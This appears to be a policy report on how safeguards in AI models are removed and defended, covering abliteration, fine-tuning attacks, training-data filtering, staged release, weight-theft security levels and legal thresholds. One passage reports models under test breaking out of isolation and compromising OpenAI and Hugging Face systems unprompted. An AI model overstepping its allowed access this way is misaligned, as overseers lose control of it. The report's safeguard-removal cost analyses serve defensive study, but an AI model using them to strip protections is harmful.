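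TAR withstood abliteration better than SEAM did. On one set of requests, abliteration raised the compliance of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 2% to 73% when it was protected by SEAM, and from 5% to 26% when it was protected by TAR. These figures overstate how well a single edit works, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variations of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. When they chose one variation in advance, the SEAM model answered 58% of the requests and the TAR model 6%. On another set, though, one variation was enough to raise the TAR model's compliance from 4% to 30%. TAR therefore gives some protection against a kind of attack it wasn't designed for, but an attacker could keep several edited copies and put each request to all of them.

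Kuo and colleagues propose adding simulated abliteration to the defensive training, which lowers the success of these simple attacks by 10% to 20%. Even if that means a drop of 20 percentage points, the SEAM model would still answer more than half of the requests in the first set. The added training also prepares the model for only one more attack. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a model remains vulnerable as long as its weights still contain the harmful knowledge.

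### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

O'Brien and colleagues tested this strategy in *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text, and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. A quick search flagged documents containing technical terms common in papers on dangerous biology, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. This cut about 8% of the main collection, including a good deal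 of harmless science.

The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, its 2,880 GPU-hours would cost $5,760. GLM-5's training data was about 52 times as large, so filtering it the same way would cost roughly $300,000, or about 3% of the estimated compute cost of its main training run. A bad filter is the greater financial risk. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover the mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

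The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. Without multiple-choice answers, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on specialist biology text for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens), and the models still resisted relearning the material. That is more than ten times the resistance of the best defences added after the main training run. Fine-tuning on ordinary text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of those defences. Filtering could therefore also protect against companies accidentally weakening a model.

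Filtering training data has worked less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Models trained without toxic text, for example, have not consistently been harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise scientific facts come from few documents, while a model can be rude or eager to help with a crime without knowing anything precise. A filtered model that no longer refuses requests will probably still try to answer a question about a biological weapon, but with much less knowledge.

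Filtering's success in biology may also depend on how well the developer does it. Casper and colleagues contrast that success with OpenAI's gpt-oss, where Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they checked the result, so it is hard to tell why the outcomes differed.

A more serious weakness is that users can supply the missing information themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that an expert could answer from memory but others would find hard without the relevant scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, made it harder for them to use the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.

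A user can give a model a search tool instead of finding the documents by hand. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, the user could have found it without the model. This is a good argument for a single fact on a public page, but a weaker one for a task that requires finding and combining many papers, which a model can do faster than a novice. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's modified gpt-oss on biology tests came from a web browser and the loss of refusals. But human experts search their own field better than non-experts do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be worse than an unfiltered one, though they knew of no direct test on large models.

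O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, but this did not help and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. *Fool's Gold* had more success with false answers that appeared only after someone removed the model's refusals.

### What that resistance is worth in dollars

Resistance to 300 million tokens sounds like a lot, but the compute is cheap. For a model with 40 billion active weights, about as many as GLM-5, the calculation is

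6 × (4×10^10) × (3×10^8) = 7.2×10^19 FLOP

7.2×10^19 / (4×10^14 × 3,600) = 50 GPU-hours, or $100

This assumes that the processors work at full training speed throughout. In the experiment, each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 GPU-hours, while the same formula gives about 9 for a model of that size. If a larger model were equally inefficient to train, it would take about 195 GPU-hours instead of 50 and cost $390.

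That amount would pay only for an attack the small models withstood, so restoring the missing knowledge probably costs more. The table shows the cost if it takes 10 or 100 times as much training.

| Further training | At full efficiency | At the efficiency in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million tokens | $100 | $390 |
| 3 billion tokens | $1,000 | $3,900 |
| 30 billion tokens | $10,000 | $39,000 |

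*Calculated for a model with 40 billion active weights at $2 per GPU-hour.*

Even the highest figure is less than four months' rent for the server needed to run GLM-5.3. O'Brien and colleagues accept that compute is a weak barrier, since someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly afford a few thousand more.

Good training text is harder to get. The 305 million tokens in the experiment came from two passes through about 24,000 biology documents, part of a larger collection of research data and test questions that cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that high-quality data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need significant expert input. Cheaper processors wouldn't reduce that cost, and they wouldn't help a buyer who can't recognize a flawed laboratory method or judge whether the model has learned the right thing.

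An attacker could pay less or more than $200,000. That figure includes the cost of writing tests, which an attacker might not need, but the documents were fairly harmless substitutes for truly dangerous information, which may be much harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody has a good understanding of how the effort put into such data affects the result.

Scarce data also stops being a barrier once someone shares it, as people already do with adapters. An attacker may not need to restore the filtered knowledge if another developer has published an unfiltered model of similar ability. Removing that model's refusals would cost hundreds or a few thousand dollars, and the model could also help write training data for the filtered one. Filtering will therefore do little to reduce overall risk unless most developers of leading open models adopt it.

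The conversion to dollars is rough for several other reasons. The experimental models were small and were trained on about a fiftieth as much text as GLM-5. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn a subject, or may work out missing facts from harmless text on related subjects, and either would make restoration cheaper. But holding a model with 744 billion weights takes many more processors, which could make restoration more expensive. The tests measured answers to short questions, not the ability to guide someone through laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that a different attack might work better than theirs. Compute is still unlikely to be the main obstacle, but the experiments don't establish whether $390 would restore a large model's dangerous knowledge.

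### Whether filtering can work for hacking

Hacking knowledge is much harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of biological weapons. A model can give ordinary medical advice without knowing how to make a pathogen more transmissible. But a model that can read unfamiliar code, find a bug and test a repair already has most of the skills it needs to find a security flaw. Removing all text that teaches those skills would ruin it as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open question for data filtering.

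GLM-5.3 offers some evidence that filtering the main training data would not be enough, because all its improvement over GLM-5.2 came after the stage where O'Brien and colleagues applied their filter. KIberblick reports that, according to its model card, the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected. In two-hour runs on a test of building attacks, the number of tasks completed rose from 29 to 105. This doesn't prove that filtering would have failed, because there is no version of GLM-5.3 with a filtered base to compare it with.

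A developer could instead leave security exercises out of the later training. How much this would help depends on where GLM-5.3's ability came from. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai attributed it to longer and more varied training tasks for a general coding model, though those tasks included the security practice that Axios reported. If most of the ability came from general coding practice, leaving out the security exercises would make little difference.

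The scarcity of data also gives less protection against misuse in cybersecurity than in biology. Someone training a model in biology needs reliable specialist text and can confirm many answers only in a laboratory. A computer can check whether an attack on software has worked, so a model can learn by trial and error without an expert to write the answers. The contrast between OpenAI's results with gpt-oss and Z.ai's with GLM-5.3 suggests that this training still takes skill.

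Filtering would also make models less useful to defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical, according to Axios. A filter strict enough to prevent GLM-5.3 from attacking software would probably have made it much worse at finding flaws. A developer could perhaps remove only material on turning a known flaw into a working attack, but much of that work is programming and debugging.

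### Delaying the release of weights

A developer who can't make the weights safe can still release them in stages. Selected testers first use the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor their use and change the safeguards or release plan if something goes wrong. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. It gave chosen partners access, spent two weeks on security assessments and stronger safeguards, and published the weights on 28 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying an open release on safety grounds.

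The safeguards that Z.ai described included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights. The company also promised to restrict the most sensitive security functions to verified users, but it can enforce that only on its own service. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary controls with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for access to their most capable hacking models.

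KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved in the two weeks. When Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 at Anthropic, simple techniques still got past its safeguards in most attempts, so the extra work did not make removal expensive. It may have made the model more resistant than it was on 14 August, but there is no comparable result for the earlier version.

The delay gave the selected partners time to look for flaws before attackers could download the model, but it added little to the time they already had. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so another two weeks lengthened the wait by less than a tenth. UK AISI treats the months-long lag as a chance for organisations with access to the best closed models to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Delaying release by several months would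 give them much more time, but a developer competing on openness has a strong commercial reason not to wait that long.

A developer could try removing the safeguards itself within two weeks. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 would have fitted into that time on one eight-processor server. The developer would then know what the public could soon make from the weights, and could still decide not to release them. Few developers publish such tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it to be harmful before release.

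Other kinds of staged release would give users part of the model's benefits without the full weights. A developer can keep some layers of the network on its own servers, though this slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. It can make the model run only on secure hardware, which few users have. It could also publish the weights in encrypted form, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and GLM-5.3 is thousands of times larger.

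## What this means for protecting model weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets everything the model has learned without most of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection around Astra, a model then close to release. The only layer in the weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also runs classifiers that screen the model's use, and it searches past activity for abuse so that it can stop the people responsible.

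Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer with bad intentions is therefore almost five times less likely to succeed with Astra, but the improvement would make very little difference to someone who stole the weights. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals, and a thief could probably do much the same to either OpenAI model.

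The total cost of misusing stolen weights is roughly

cost of theft + cost of removing refusals + cost of running the model

Removing the safeguards from a model like GLM-5.3 costs about $4,400 in compute, and running a full-size copy costs about $35,000 a month. Refusal training therefore adds about four days' running costs to the expense of using an unaligned copy.

Nobody has published the cost of removing refusals from a stolen closed model. It could be higher than the $4,400 for GLM-5.3, because the model might be larger, public tools wouldn't support its design, and a thief who took only the weights would have to write software to run them. But even ten times as much, $44,000, would be little more than a month's hardware rental.

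Developers should therefore base a model's security on what it could do without its refusals. By Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, the largest Llama was about twenty times as dangerous in biology without its refusals, so anyone who based its security on the released version would have badly underestimated the danger. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises assessing a model as if it will help with any request to the best of its ability.

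Hosting companies may still provide an outside check after a model's weights are stolen. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that large models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres. A hosting company could shut down a stolen model if it noticed one, but this wouldn't stop a state that has its own data centres.

### RAND's five security levels

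*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, is the standard reference on guarding weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Upper limit on their effort | $4,400 removal cost as a share of that budget |
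| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 440% |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 44% |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 0.4% |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 0.04% |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 0.0004% |

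*The last column is calculated from Anthropic's bill for GLM-5.3.*

The cost of removing safeguards might deter an amateur who found an unguarded copy of the weights, although the cost of renting a server would probably deter them first. For attackers who can get past serious defences, removal takes less than half a percent of their budget. Keeping dangerous biology out of the training data could add more to an attacker's costs, because the text needed to replace it may cost tens of thousands of dollars.

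Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. But according to *Security*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected this to become rarer.

The size of a model also helps to protect it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a thief could send out only 1 megabit a second without setting off an alarm, a full-size copy of GLM-5.3 would take

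1,508 × 10^9 bytes × 8 / 10^6 ≈ 12 million seconds ≈ 140 days

to copy. The same connection could carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second, so such a limit needn't interfere much with a machine that only sends answers to users. The smallest compressed version of GLM-5.3 would take 20 days. The thief would have to compress the model inside the developer's own systems, which takes computing time and gives the developer another chance to notice.

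Several projects have since tried to work out what the top level would require. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, partly because AI is making weaker attackers more capable. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for data centres, appeared in May 2026. Its developers want researchers to be able to work under it without losing too much productivity, since a laboratory whose security prevented experiments would soon fall behind.

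People also disagree about whether SL4 is enough for the most powerful models. In a comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, one reader objected that an SL4 system would withstand routine attacks by states but not top-priority ones. The objection is strong for any model that a state would make it a priority to steal.

### What the leading developers promise

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The security part of that standard required Anthropic to judge whether a model was highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal its weights. The same month, Anthropic widened the group of attackers that the standard excluded. It had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

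Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It separately recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly SL4 once a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate the work of large research teams. In both cases it lists stolen and modified weights among the threats. At the research threshold, it also says a developer should be able to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

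Anthropic says it can't commit to those recommendations alone, because less careful rivals could overtake a developer that stopped to meet them. That argument is reasonable for pausing development but weaker for security, since guarding weights also protects a company's investment. Cost is probably the bigger obstacle. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which announces the policy's third version, cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

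In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. On those dates, the models that call for SL4 could exist months before the improvements are complete, though Anthropic hopes to finish early. It aims to be highly protected against "most attackers" but says it can't guarantee any particular level of effectiveness.

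Anthropic has made some progress on stronger measures. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company doubted it could move to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon, though it had done less on physical security to match. It had also built a system that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This would help detect secret changes to a model in place, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying one.

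OpenAI publishes less about which attackers it expects to stop. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and staff screening among its protections for unreleased weights. It also restricts outgoing connections from the systems that run models. The framework doesn't specify a RAND security level or name any attacker as out of scope, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI expects to stop a crime syndicate or a state.

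OpenAI links security to capability. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a High rating, and also during development for a Critical rating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, notes that a High rating in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating.

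OpenAI had to decide on new security requirements in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports stronger encryption and protection of the weights, tighter network access and a pause in any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. This is a good example of basing security on a model's capabilities, although the company was still putting the controls in place after training the model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI was also preparing another version of the framework.

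Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended about SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Like Anthropic, it presented these as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it followed them might depend on what others did. SL2 looks too low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because it isn't designed to stop crime syndicates, insiders or states. A syndicate could steal the model and sell copies to people unable to steal it themselves.

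### When open models catch up within months

If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, stealing a closed model's weights gives the thief only a temporary advantage, because the thief could wait and download a similar model instead. This is a serious objection to spending heavily on security, and a simple mathematical model shows how strong it is.

Suppose the thief's advantage at any moment is proportional to the number of months before an open model catches up. If r months remain when the thief gets the weights, and g is the advantage gained per month of lead, the total value of the theft is

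g × r² / 2

Halving the time left cuts the value to a quarter. With a six-month lag after release, the values compare as follows.

| Time of theft | Months left | Value compared with theft on release day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months before release | 9 | 225% |
| Release day | 6 | 100% |
| Three months after release | 3 | 25% |
| Five months after release | 1 | 3% |

In practice, the value declines less smoothly because open models improve in jumps, as Z.ai's did with GLM-5.3. A stolen model can lose most of its value in a day, or keep it for longer than the average lag suggests.

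Anthropic uses similar reasoning to rate jailbreaks. Its explanation of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the same principle to model theft, exempting a model from the code's security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one.

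The objection is weakest when a few months are enough to do lasting damage. An attacker can use a stolen model to find unknown software flaws and keep them secret. The flaws stay useful until someone fixes them, even if an open model matches the stolen one the following week. Stolen passwords and the design of a biological weapon can also stay useful after an open model catches up.

A theft can also cancel the head start that developers give defenders. If someone had stolen Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers would have been looking for flaws in the same software as Anthropic's selected partners, before those flaws were fixed. The quiet first month after GLM-5.3's release gives some support to Lambert's view that the world would have coped with such a leak, but it is a poor test because GLM-5.3 arrived after five months of repairs.

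The simple model doesn't work for AI research, because it assumes that the thief makes no further progress with the stolen weights. Suppose a company has a model that doubles its pace of research, and a state's developers are six months behind. Over the next six months, the state would make six months of progress without the model while the company made twelve, so the gap would grow to twelve months. If the state stole the model and had as much computing power as the company, it would catch up immediately and then keep pace. After six months, a model stolen for hacking would have lost its value, but one stolen for research would have gained the state a year of progress at the old pace. The state might well have less computing power, which would reduce the gain.

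Waiting for an open model to catch up is therefore a good option for an ordinary criminal but a poor one for a state that wants to lead in AI. A developer can reasonably loosen security against criminal syndicates as a model ages, provided it checks that an open model has matched the ability that matters most.

### What to protect first

| Priority | Asset | What an attacker gains | Most useful protection |
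| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unreleased models | The longest lead over open models and over defenders | Few copies, isolated systems, limits on outgoing data |
| 2 | Helpful-only versions | A model that needs no modification and that an insider can misuse in place | Access for very few people, full logs, deletion after testing |
| 3 | Released closed models | A lead that shrinks each month | Protection on every server that runs them |
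| 4 | Training methods | Cheaper training for anyone who already has the computers | Dividing knowledge among teams, staff screening |
| 5 | Fine-tuning access | Compliance from a model that stays on the developer's servers | Checks on the modified model's answers |

*The order assumes that the main concern is misuse by someone outside the company.*

Protecting unreleased models comes first because defenders outside the developer have had no chance to prepare for them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had a model it did not currently plan to release. The company was also less confident than before in its assessment of that model's risks, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability. A thief would therefore get a model whose limits even its developer didn't fully know.

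A thief who steals a helpful-only version doesn't have to remove refusals, but that saves only a few thousand dollars and some time. If removal took eleven and a half days, as it might for GLM-5.3 on one server, the delay would reduce the value of a release-day theft by about 12% in the simple model. So an ordinary copy of the same weights needs nearly as much protection as the helpful-only version.

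The stronger reason for ranking helpful-only versions second is that an insider can misuse one without stealing it, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover the sophisticated insiders best placed to do so. In its recommendations for the most capable models, Anthropic acknowledges that internal tools have fewer restrictions than public ones.

A model that can break out of isolation and compromise other systems might also reach weights that its testers never meant to expose. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models running with reduced safeguards, during internal tests of their hacking ability, broke out of the systems meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

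Released closed models rank third because their lead shrinks, but they are probably the easiest to steal because a company has to keep copies wherever it serves customers, often on another company's machines. An unreleased model can stay in one place, which is a reason to apply the strictest controls before release, when they interfere with the fewest users.

RAND extended its framework to cover training methods in a later report and found them far harder to contain than weights, because the knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Limits on outgoing data can't stop employees from taking what they remember to a new employer.

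The value of those methods depends on who takes them. Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms works out to about 2.4-fold in six months. For a developer six months behind, a training run that costs $139 million with the best methods would therefore cost

$139 million × 2.4 ≈ $330 million

so stealing the methods could save about $190 million on one run. A state or a rival company would value that highly, and for an analyst concerned mainly with states, training methods belong above released models. A criminal group that can't afford the run gains nothing.

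### Fine-tuning access to closed models

In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues, working with FAR.AI, reported on attempts to remove refusals through developers' own fine-tuning services. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. They also tested an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters from DeepSeek's R1 series.

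Before fine-tuning, the four models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest score for harmfulness, a measure of how specific and convincing the answers were, was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored over 80% and refused very little. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services screened training data for harmful material, but this didn't stop the researchers. Murphy and colleagues also read some of the answers, which mattered because one version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% even though it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse.

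They also found that a simple filter on the modified models' answers, which the companies had not used, would have stopped these attacks, though perhaps not more sophisticated ones. Fine-tuning access is the cheapest weakness for an attacker to use, but it comes last in the ranking because a developer can still add such a filter.

The companies now use many more safeguards on their newest models. Anthropic combines classifiers, access controls and later monitoring for Fable 5, and OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and watches for abuse spread over several conversations. If these checks also cover customers' fine-tuned models, they go well beyond the filter that Murphy and colleagues asked for. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no separate rule for models that customers have modified, so an analyst shouldn't assume that the checks cover them.

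Choosing which models to offer for fine-tuning is a more reliable control. Anthropic offered it for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, so customers could remove a weak model's refusals but could not fine-tune the company's best model. If a developer limits fine-tuning to models no more capable than existing open ones, an attacker gains almost nothing new.

### Legal thresholds

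Regulators have mostly drawn their lines by training compute, of which removing refusals uses very little. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For GLM-5, the threshold would be

6.8×10^24 / 3 ≈ 2.3×10^24 FLOP

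which would cost about $3.1 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 could have used at most about one part in 750 of that.

If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that the law treats as posing systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. Even the lower threshold is about ten times what Anthropic's work could have used.

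Adding dangerous abilities to a model could also fall outside the rule. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a seven-figure budget. At the low end, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, or about 7×10^23 FLOP, which is less than a third of the threshold for a model the size of GLM-5.

American state laws set higher compute thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including their own later fine-tuning. If someone else downloads the model and removes its refusals, the original developer's compute doesn't count toward their total. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also starts at 10^26. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, so this threshold can miss frontier models as well as modified ones.

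California addresses theft more directly. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they protect unreleased weights from being altered or taken by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, and it places no duty on the startup that sells access to a modified GLM-5.3 unless the startup has trained its own frontier model.
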